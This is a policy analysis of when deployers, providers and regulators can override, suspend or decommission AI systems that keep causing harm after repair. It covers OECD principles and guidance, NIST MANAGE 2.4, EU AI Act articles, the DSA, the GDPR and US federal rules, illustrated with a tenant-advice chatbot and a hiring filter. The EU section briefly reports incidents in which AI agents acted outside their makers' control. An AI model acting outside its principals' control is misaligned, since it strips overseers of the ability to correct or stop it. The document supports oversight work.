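# When to override, restrict or retire an AI system that keeps causing harm after repair

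## What the OECD principle asks for, and what it leaves open

Organisations use AI systems to advise people, screen applications and make decisions, and some of these systems harm people. The usual response is to repair the system by retraining the model, filtering its output, giving it a new instruction or changing the workflow around it. Sometimes the harm comes back. The organisation then has to choose whether to repair the system again, narrow its use, pause it or end its use permanently, and it seldom chooses to stop. The best-known international text on that choice is one sentence in the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries.

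Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices. The software company that built the chatbot and supplies it under its own name is the *provider*, and the charity, which uses it in its own service, is the *deployer*. No one has ever broken into the system, and it has never gone down. But it keeps telling tenants that they have thirty days to answer a notice when they have fourteen, and some miss the deadline. The provider adds an instruction to read the date off the notice. The answers are right for three weeks, and then the error returns for tenants who paste in only part of the notice. The provider next adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a number of days, and the chatbot starts telling tenants that there is no hurry.

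Both changes were *repairs*. The charity could ask for a third, but it has other options. A human adviser can *override* the chatbot, replacing its answer with the right one while the system stays in use. The charity can *restrict* it to questions about rent and parking. A *suspension* takes the chatbot offline temporarily and lets it return only if it meets stated *return conditions*, which specify the evidence required and who must accept it. A *rollback* returns it to an earlier version, which helps only if that version did not make the same mistake. *Decommissioning* is the planned and permanent end of its use, and includes dealing with its records, the services that depend on it and the tenants it has already misinformed.

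The tenants suffer *persistent harm*, a term that the OECD's principles don't contain. A working definition is harm of the same kind that recurs after a repair is in place, at or above a level the organisation set in advance. Harm is of the same kind if the injury is the same. "Thirty days" and "no hurry" are different answers, but both make a tenant miss the deadline, so the second failure is a recurrence of the first. The organisation has to set the level in advance because, after the event, people who want to keep a system can nearly always find a level that the harm stays below.

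### The wording of Principle 1.4(b)

Principle 1.4(b) of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised by member governments in May 2024) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to deal with AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". People should be able to override, repair "and/or" decommission such systems "safely as needed".

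Principle 1.4(b) does not specify who must act. The Recommendation is addressed to all "AI actors", according to their roles, and the OECD's definition of AI actors includes organisations that deploy or operate AI. That covers both the charity and its supplier, but 1.4(b) does not divide the work between them. The phrase "as appropriate" loosens the duty further. It can sensibly be read as requiring proportion, so that a tool that suggests meeting times needs less machinery than one that advises on evictions. As written, though, the text leaves the organisation that must build the mechanism to judge how much is appropriate.

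"Risk causing undue harm" covers harm that has not yet happened, so nobody has to wait for an injury. "Undue" implies that some harm is acceptable, but the Recommendation has no scale for judging how much. Principle 1.4(a) uses a similar phrase, "unreasonable" safety risks. For that phrase, the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers readers to consumer protection law, where legislators have already set such limits, and leaves governments to work out how far those laws apply to AI. It has no similar guidance on undue harm, and its rationale does not discuss the override clause at all. The rationale still covers traceability and risk management, which governments moved to a different principle in 2024.

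The charity's case depends on the next words, "undesired behaviour", which follow an "or" and so require no injury, security breach or outage. Principle 1.4(a) already covers systems that fail under attack or in adverse conditions. Clause (b) also covers a chatbot that runs perfectly but misadvises tenants, and a screening tool that does exactly what its designers intended but produces results nobody wants. This breadth creates a problem, because the OECD does not say whose desires count. A provider may accept an error rate that its customer cannot, and tenants may object to something that both companies find tolerable.

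The principle requires that people be able to override, repair or decommission a system, but "as needed" leaves open whether they ever do so. "And/or" sets no order among the three, so a deployer may retire a system without first trying to repair it. The principle does not list restriction, suspension or rollback. These are perhaps implicit, as partial or temporary forms of the three named actions, but an organisation that built only the named mechanisms would lack the ones it is likely to want first.

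"Safely" refers to how the system is stopped. If the charity switches the chatbot off on a Friday evening and has no adviser on the telephone, some tenants will miss their deadlines because they can't get an answer. That is a reason to prepare the fallback before anyone needs it.

The new clause in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ministers adopted on 3 May 2024, uses the words "safely as needed". The background note printed with the Recommendation describes the clause differently, as letting people stop systems "safely by human interaction". The adopted words govern, and the OECD warns that additional material like the note does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. An automatic cut-off that takes the chatbot offline after ten complaints would satisfy the adopted text but might not satisfy the note.

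### What the 2024 revision added

The principles had no override clause before May 2024. Until then, Principle 1.4 consisted of a general demand for robust, secure and safe systems, a paragraph on traceability (keeping records of data and decisions so that others can examine them) and a paragraph on risk management (OECD, 2024). The closest provision to an override was "capacity for human determination", which Principle 1.2 listed among the safeguards for rights and democratic values. The revision moved traceability and risk management to Principle 1.5, on accountability, and replaced them with the override clause and a new clause on information integrity.

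In a report to ministers dated 24 April 2024, the OECD (2024) explained that it had proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The drafters had more dramatic failures in mind than a housing chatbot that gives a wrong deadline, but their wording covers both. The report's summary of the proposal mentions only the need to "retire" systems that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour, which is weak evidence that the drafters did not mean the order of the verbs to make retirement a last stage after repair. The word "safely" was not in the proposed wording but is in the text that ministers adopted nine days later.

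The earlier definition of an AI system's lifecycle already allowed for a decision to retire a system "at any point during the operation and monitoring phase". The 2024 text keeps that sentence and adds "retire/decommission" to the list of phases. The OECD considered the new definition clearer and the same in substance. Deployers can cite the sentence on retirement to argue that a system may properly be retired before its contract ends or its successor is ready.

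### What the principle does not settle

The principle doesn't specify how many wrong answers are too many, or whether the charity should stop after the second failed repair or the fifth. The Recommendation also has no rule about who decides if the provider wants to try again and the charity wants to stop. Nor does it set a standard of evidence. The charity might act on a handful of complaints, or the provider might insist on a controlled test before it accepts that the repair failed. If the chatbot is taken offline, the principle doesn't specify what evidence is needed to bring it back.

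Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD post on the 2024 update, defends non-binding principles on the ground that governments can fit them to national conditions at a manageable pace. According to the post, the principles have 47 adherents, including the European Union. Adherence is a political commitment, since the OECD classes its Recommendations as "not legally binding" but expects adherents to do their best to implement them. Governments make this commitment, so a company that builds no override mechanism breaks no OECD rule. It may break a national one, though few countries have binding rules on stopping a harmful system.

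### The due diligence guidance of February 2026

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* partly fills these gaps. Due diligence here means a business's continuing work to find, prevent and answer for harm that it causes or is linked to. Two OECD committees approved the text on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February (OECD, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, and it applies to AI the six steps that the OECD already recommends to multinational enterprises: adopt policies, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate, and provide a remedy. Each step comes with practical examples, which the OECD does not intend as an exhaustive checklist.

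Preparation for stopping a system begins in Step 1, where the OECD advises companies to set risk-tolerance thresholds, plan for failures, and have processes for decommissioning systems without creating new risks. Step 2 gives four factors for ranking harms: how serious they are, how many people they affect, how reversible they are, and how likely they are. These factors help clarify terms like "undue". Losing a home is serious and hard to reverse, so the harm from the charity's chatbot ranks high on two of the factors even if only a few tenants follow its advice.

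Step 3 contains the advice on pausing. It begins with a general instruction to cease activities that cause or contribute to harm. The OECD adds that where "significant adverse impacts are imminent or severe harms are actually occurring", companies involved in building, deploying or operating AI systems should cease development and deployment responsibly until they can manage the risks sufficiently. This goes beyond Principle 1.4(b) because it calls for stopping a system, not just being able to stop it. Once harm is under way, however, the condition covers only *severe* harm, which leaves out a system that does moderate damage every week for a year.

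On the question of who decides, the OECD's answer is to decide beforehand. It describes a response plan, drawn up before deployment, that could cover:

- the scenarios that call for a correction, and the triggers for noticing them;
- the members of the response team, who should include lawyers, business staff and outside experts as well as engineers;
- the decisions that belong to each person, and how far they share authority;
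- how much of the response is automatic;
- whether the plan binds the people who would carry it out.

The last item matters most for persistent harm. A trigger that managers may waive is easy to waive after a repair that looked promising.

The passage closest to the charity's problem is a short box on temporary or permanent suspension (the latter is called decommissioning above). The OECD suggests that a suspension protocol can include a process for authorising a system's return, with extensive testing and ideally with outside participants. It says there should be "a high bar" for redeploying a model that is demonstrably capable of causing harm. If fixes are impossible or not "sufficiently robust", the company should pursue an alternative, such as decommissioning the model. This does link failed repair to retirement, but only loosely, because the OECD does not define "sufficiently robust".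 The box also accompanies a list of measures against misuse, although its reasoning does not depend on a malicious user.

Summaries can make this advice sound firmer than it is. The law firm Freshfields, in *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), tells companies that the guidance "calls for" safeguards to pause systems, "with clear protocols for reassessment". The OECD uses "could" for the response plan and "can include" for the process of authorising a system's return.

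Two other features of the text weaken it for a case of repeated failure. First, the explicit advice on ceasing deployment and on suspension is for companies active in the AI lifecycle. The separate list for companies that only use AI covers consultation with workers, independent tests and disclosure, but not switching a system off. Users still fall under the general instruction to cease harmful activities, and a company can belong to more than one group, but a deployer that read only the list for users would miss that instruction. Second, the OECD describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and not of perfection, which is fair to a small charity with one engineer but could also be cited by a provider to defend a fifth repair.

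The OECD recommends a roadmap for ending activities that are hard to stop, such as government services or work under long contracts. It notes that a company may benefit from explaining the difficulty in public. It sets no time limit for the roadmap.

Step 3 also covers businesses linked to harm that a supplier or customer causes. Such a business may continue the relationship while the other party works through a corrective plan with clear timelines and indicators, suspend the relationship, or end it. The OECD treats ending it as a last resort, for cases where mitigation has failed or is not feasible, or where the harm is severe enough. Staying is often preferable if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. A provider that has already sold a system can also put pressure on the deployer by restricting the support, updates or servers the system depends on.

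This preference for staying with a provider is not a reason to leave a harmful tool switched on. The charity can suspend the chatbot this afternoon and keep its contract with the provider for another year. The OECD is cautious about leaving partly because so few companies develop general-purpose AI that a customer may have no other provider to turn to. Where a company cannot leave, the OECD advises it to report the situation internally, keep monitoring, and reconsider when circumstances change.

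Civil society groups that had worked on the guidance were disappointed with it. OECD Watch, a network of such groups, objects that the guidance neither lists the range of harms AI causes to human rights, workers and the environment nor gives worked examples of them. It also objects that the text overlooks governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. It still finds the guidance useful, because the six steps stress engagement with affected people throughout and cover matters that many parallel standards miss. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, was harsher. Its *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* dismisses the document as "little more than a collection of broadly available information", and complains that affected people are informed and consulted but have no part in monitoring risks or deciding how to mitigate them.

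The first objection bears directly on stopping a system, because a threshold has to be set for a particular harm and the OECD text names no priority harms. The OECD chose not to prescribe which risks matter most because, according to Freshfields, a process-oriented text stays usable across jurisdictions and as the technology changes. TUAC's complaint is partly overstated, since Step 1 includes a plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" how a company implements its processes. But TUAC is right about decisions. The OECD wants companies to consult the people affected when they devise a response, but Step 3 doesn't give tenants or workers a vote on whether the chatbot comes back.

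### NIST's MANAGE 2.4

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers deployers something closer to operating instructions. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, contains the relevant item, MANAGE 2.4. It requires that mechanisms "are in place and applied", and responsibilities "are assigned and understood", to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". The OECD repeats the three verbs in Step 3 of its guidance.

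Set beside Principle 1.4(b), the item is stricter about action and people. "Applied" means that a mechanism on paper is not enough, and someone must hold the responsibility and know it. It is narrower about the trigger. A system that harms people while working exactly as its makers intended shows "undesired behaviour" in the OECD's sense, but its outcomes may be quite consistent with intended use. NIST partly closes this gap in its explanation, where it turns from intended use to negative impacts and lists circumstances in which bypassing, disengaging or deactivating a system may be necessary:

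- the system has reached the end of its lifetime;
- risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the mitigation that is feasible does not meet legal requirements, norms or standards;
- monitoring reveals an impending risk, and nobody can find or carry out a feasible mitigation in time.

In the last three circumstances, repair has failed or is unavailable. The charity could invoke the third of these as soon as it became clear that neither it nor its supplier could make the chatbot state deadlines correctly, without first counting repairs.

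NIST suggests that an organisation regularly review its thresholds for bypass and deactivation, along with its plans for backup systems, and work out beforehand how a shutdown would affect upstream and downstream services. After a shutdown, the organisation should preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review and look for the root cause. It should also set criteria for redeployment, and decommission but preserve any component that it cannot update to meet them. That last instruction is firmer than anything in the OECD's texts because it rules out returning such a component to use. Elsewhere in the same chapter, NIST says more bluntly that organisations should decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances, including third-party systems.

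NIST prescribes no error rate, no limit on repairs and no particular officer to make the decision, so two deployers of the same chatbot could both follow MANAGE 2.4 fully and reach opposite results. The item may also change, because on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released for public comment a draft successor to the whole framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft keeps govern, map, measure and manage as its elements. Organisations that cite MANAGE 2.4 in their policies or contracts should quote its wording as well as its number.

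## Legal duties and powers to stop a system in the European Union

The OECD's recommendations don't bind companies, but in the European Union the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) makes several of them legal duties backed by fines. The Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates products such as lifts and toys. The provider must make the system safe before selling it, the deployer must use it as instructed, and a national *market surveillance authority*, which polices products already on sale, can order a dangerous system off the market. Most of the duties concern *high-risk* systems, which are safety components of regulated products and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

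The housing charity's chatbot is probably not high-risk. Annex III's entry on the administration of justice covers systems that courts and dispute-resolution bodies use, not advice to tenants. The Act would give tenants little more than a right to know that they are talking to a machine. The Act treats hiring tools differently. Suppose an employer buys a tool that filters job applications, and it keeps rejecting people who have been away from work through illness or disability. The provider retrains it to ignore career gaps, but it then rejects many of the same people because their last job was short.

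Annex III includes filters of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the employer's and provider's duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, these duties will still affect an employer that is choosing a tool or writing a contract now.

### What the deployer and the provider must do

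Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a single output. Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system, so it sets no evidence threshold or deadline for using these powers and does not oblige anyone to stop the system.

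Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the rule leaves open who may stop the system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state. Article 26(2) partly answers the first question by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A safe state is harder to define. If the employer stops the hiring tool halfway through a vacancy, the tool will have judged half the applicants and a person will judge the rest, which may create a new unfairness.

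Article 26(5) places the duty to stop on the deployer, here the employer. If the employer has "reason to consider" that using the tool as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, "without undue delay", inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This is the Act's most useful provision against persistent harm because suspicion is enough to trigger it. The employer doesn't have to prove discrimination, obtain the provider's agreement or allow another repair first.

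However, a mistake counts as a "risk" under the Act only if it creates a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's intended purpose, a definition taken from EU product law. This standard is close to the OECD's "undue" and no easier to measure. Article 26(5) also sets no conditions for putting a system back into use. After the next retraining, the employer could switch the tool back on without anyone's consent, provided the employer no longer had reason to think it posed a risk.

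Article 20 sets out the provider's main duty. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaches the Act must "immediately" bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". *Withdrawal* stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers. *Recall* applies to systems customers already have, which are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authority.

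Article 20 has two weaknesses when a repair has failed. It applies only when a system breaches the Act, so a provider can accept that its system is harming applicants and still deny that it has to act. It also lets the provider choose the remedy and sets no limit on the number of repairs. EU consumer contract law, by contrast, can let a buyer end the contract after one failed repair.

Under Article 73, providers must also report a *serious incident* to the authority in the country where it happened. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against disabled applicants. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15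 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A provider could breach this rule if it hurriedly retrains the hiring tool and so destroys the evidence of why the tool rejected people. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

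A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. A provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, according to the Commission's draft guidance as described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

### When the authority takes over

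Under Article 79(2), an authority that has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act, even if the authority has received no report. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator (the provider, the deployer or another firm in the supply chain) to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline the authority sets. That deadline cannot be longer than 15 working days and may be shorter under other EU product law.

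The 15-day limit covers only the operator's time to comply. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation. Product law also gives the operator at least 10 working days to be heard before the authority issues the order, unless the matter is urgent. In a non-urgent case, about five weeks could therefore pass between the authority's conclusion that the hiring tool breaks the law and the provider's deadline for fixing it.

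Article 79(5) requires the authority to act if the operator does not take "adequate corrective action" in time. The authority must then prohibit or restrict the system's supply on the national market, or withdraw or recall the system. This is close to a rule on failed repair. The authority judges whether the repair was adequate, and the operator has no right to a second attempt.

A repair that works only at first is difficult to deal with. The first change to the charity's chatbot worked for three weeks, or 15 working days. A similar repair to the hiring tool could look adequate at the deadline and fail a week later. The authority could argue that a repair that failed so soon was never adequate, but the provider would answer that it had met the order and that the authority must start a new evaluation. The EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation, which also covers AI systems, gives the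 authority a better argument. Article 16(5) requires the authority to ensure that the product leaves the market, or to restrict its supply, if the non-compliance or the risk *persists*.

A ban in one member state can lead to restrictions across the EU. The national authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also restrict the system. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the authority and the operator, then decides under Article 81 whether the measure is justified. If it is not, the country must lift it.

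Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The hiring tool might pass every test of its data and documentation and keep rejecting disabled people. After an Article 79 evaluation, and after consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority can require the operator to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. The 15-day limit does not apply. This is the Act's closest provision to the OECD's "undesired behaviour", because a provider can't defend itself by showing that the system works as designed and meets the rules. But the operator will usually propose to remove the risk with another repair.

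The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, and deployers that are independent of the provider. If the hiring tool came from a company that also built the underlying model, the AI Office would deal with that company and a national authority would deal with the employer.

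A national authority that suspects the provider can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order compliance within "a reasonable period" and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can recall a system after notifying the national authority. It can also accept an operator's promises, make them binding and close the case. Under Article 75b, the AI Office may reopen that case if the facts change materially, or if the operator breaks its promises or supplied misleading information. If the operator keeps every promise but the harm continues, none of these grounds clearly applies, so a settlement should bind the operator to a result as well as a list of repairs.

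The Commission's draft rules for these proceedings cover the firm's access to the case file and limitation periods, but not when the AI Office should stop a system. The AI Office has five years to act, and if an infringement continues or is repeated, the five years begin only when it ends. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment in time limits.

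### Restricting or recalling a general-purpose model

*General-purpose AI models*, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them. The Commission supervises the companies that provide these models. Under Article 93, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

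Under Article 93, the Commission can request risk mitigation only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The article does not repeat that condition for the more severe measures of restriction, withdrawal or recall. The Commission would still have to show that such a measure was proportionate, so in practice it would probably want at least as much evidence. The article sets no deadline. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

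Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Paying the fine would not make the model lawful to supply. However, the Act does not give the Commission a way to switch off a model itself, so a recall depends on the provider carrying it out.

Many large providers have also promised to stop on their own initiative. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out voluntary commitments for meeting the Act's duties on models. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.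 It must then add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

The new assessment is a condition for the model's return, and Article 93 has no such condition. But under Measure 4.1 the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The threshold for systemic risk is also high. The Code's main examples are help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that makes one employer's hiring tool unfair would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

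On 11 September 2026, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their makers' control, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press briefing that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also told providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen, who quotes Regnier from AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. It had not ordered a recall, and its formal steps until then had been requests for information, which the AI Office sent in late August to more than 30 providers, mostly companies with which it had no informal contact.

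### What applies in December 2026

Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced". This is true of the Commission's powers over models, but most of the provisions that would protect the rejected job applicants do not apply yet.

| Provision | Applies from | What it reaches in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14, 20 and 26 (stop function, corrective action, suspension) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Nothing |
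| Article 73 (incident reports) | 2 August 2026 | In practice nothing, because it covers only high-risk systems |
| Article 79 (the authority's orders and bans) | 2 August 2026 | Prohibited systems, and risky systems that breach transparency rules |
| Article 82 (compliant systems that present a risk) | 2 August 2026 | In practice nothing, because it covers only high-risk systems |
| Articles 93 and 101 (measures on models, and fines) | 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models |

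The entries for Articles 73 and 82 are based on an interpretation of the timetable. Both articles formally apply, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until December 2027, so until then they cover no systems. Article 79 can be used against more systems, because a recital to the Act extends its procedure to prohibited systems and to systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties on models.

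Many hiring tools now in use may stay outside the Act even after 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The prohibitions apply regardless, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A thorough repair could count as a significant change and bring a private employer's older tool under the full Act, while a series of small patches probably would not. A provider whose tool keeps causing harm therefore has a legal reason to choose small patches even when a thorough repair would work better.

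Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Users of the chatbot Grok had made such images in large numbers. A system that its maker never intended for this purpose is also banned if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, both to prevent that reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A system can therefore become illegal if its provider's repairs keep failing. The authority could then use Article 79, and the fine could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

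As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an authority using Article 79, 82 or 93 to stop a system or model. The powers have been in force for only four months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about whether authorities will use them.

### Triggers that the regulated firm judges itself

A more serious objection to the Act is that the firms it regulates decide whether most of its triggers have been met, and these firms lose money if they have to stop a system. The provider states its system's intended purpose and can conclude that an Annex III system poses too little risk to count as high-risk. It also decides whether it has "reason to consider" the system unlawful and whether the system caused an incident. Model providers that sign the Code choose their own risk criteria.

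Article 26(5) requires the deployer, which did not build the system, to monitor it, but "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider wrote. Those instructions might tell the employer to check each month that the tool's rankings match those of its recruiters. If the recruiters also undervalue people who have been ill, the tool passes every check, and the employer, having followed the instructions, sees no reason to suspend its use.

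Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed deployers such as the employer to process sensitive data, including health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect certain biases and they follow strict safeguards. The article expressly does not oblige them to look for these biases. The duty to monitor is lighter still for banks and other financial institutions, which fulfil it by following the governance rules of financial services law.

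The wording limits how far employers can rely on their own judgement. The test is whether an employer has "reason to consider" that a tool presents a risk, and one with forty complaints on file has such a reason, whatever its managers believe. An authority can find afterwards that the employer should have suspended the tool, and the maximum fine for deployers is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The authority can also evaluate the system itself, demand documents and disagree with the provider about whether the system is high-risk. Providers that classify an Annex III system as low-risk must document their reasons and register the system. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement.

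Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the authority, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to a suspension while the authority considers the matter. The AI Office can use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

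Complaints also reveal some harms better than others. A tenant who misses a deadline can compare the chatbot's answer with the notice, but a rejected job applicant cannot tell that the tool turned down most people with the same history. Only the employer's records show that pattern, and the employer may delete the system's logs after six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires keeping them longer. For such harms, the authority depends largely on information from the firms it is supposed to check, and trade unions or equality bodies that can collect many cases are a better source than individual complaints.

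Capacity is another limit. Member states were late in setting up their authorities, which was part of the reason for the Omnibus's delay. Some evidence also suggests that lack of authority to stop a system is a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. Perez had two language models independently code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element in informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. Incident collections overrepresent events that reach the news, so the 80% is not a rate for AI systems in general. Still, the pattern suggests that a better stop button alone would not have helped the rejected applicants.

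### Two powers outside the AI Act

Authorities can also take a service offline under two older EU laws. The Digital Services Act regulates *intermediary services*, such as hosting companies, social networks and search engines. Its Article 51(3) is the EU provision that most directly addresses harm that continues after every other remedy has been tried. It applies when the national regulator has exhausted its other powers and the infringement continues, causing serious harm that no other available power can prevent.

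Even then, the regulator first requires the provider's management to adopt a plan for ending the infringement. If the plan fails, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access to the service temporarily. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court may allow extensions. Before extending it, the regulator must consider whether the provider has still failed to take the necessary measures, and whether the restriction unduly cuts people off from lawful information.

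These conditions make the power a last resort in practice, because few of the harms that AI systems cause are crimes that threaten someone's life. It is also disputed whether a stand-alone chatbot is an intermediary service, although a chatbot within a social network is easier to bring under the law. The law clearly does not cover the hiring tool.

Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban" on the processing of personal data. An AI system usually cannot run without processing its users' data, so such an order can effectively suspend it. The authority does not have to exhaust its other powers first.

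Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power on 30 March 2023 to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave people too little information, did not check users' ages and let the chatbot produce false statements about people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy the next day. In April, the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, including a clear notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

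The case shows that a European regulator can halt a popular AI service within a day and set conditions for its return within weeks. The Garante acted before OpenAI had attempted any of these changes, so this was not a case of failed repair. The power also applies only where there is a data protection problem. A data protection authority could plausibly use it against the hiring tool, which makes decisions about people from their personal data, but would struggle to use it against a chatbot whose only fault is misstating eviction law.

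The Garante could also act alone because OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU. When a company has its main European office in another member state, that country's authority normally takes the lead. Other authorities can still take urgent measures to protect people on their own territory, but those measures can last no longer than three months.

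## Legal powers to stop a system in the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia

Few AI laws outside the European Union give anyone the power to stop a system. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act target a system in operation. The others target a service or a customer's right to use a system. In California, for example, if a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

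Perez counted provisions that let an authority order a firm to interrupt a system or service, or that require a firm to interrupt it or make interruption possible. He excluded measures against a single user, such as closing an account. He also excluded laws, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law, that regulate activities older than AI, and laws that prohibit a particular output.

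These choices affect the result. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. The exclusions matter more, because they leave out the powers that American regulators have used, such as suspending a robotaxi company's permits. The forty also omit the White House rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, which contain a duty to stop. The survey is therefore good evidence that laws written for AI seldom provide for stopping it, but it does not show that regulators lack the power to do so.

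### Federal agencies' own use of AI

The clearest American duty to stop using an AI system applies to the government itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They concern *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing and employment. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees every decision.

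For such a use, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. If a use does not comply with these minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance.

This duty depends more on the agency's conduct than on the harm. Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool that keeps rejecting people who have been ill. If it tested and monitored the tool and let applicants appeal, it could argue that it complied with the minimum practices even while the rejections continued. The memorandum's overview goes further, requiring agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they cannot properly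 mitigate its risks.

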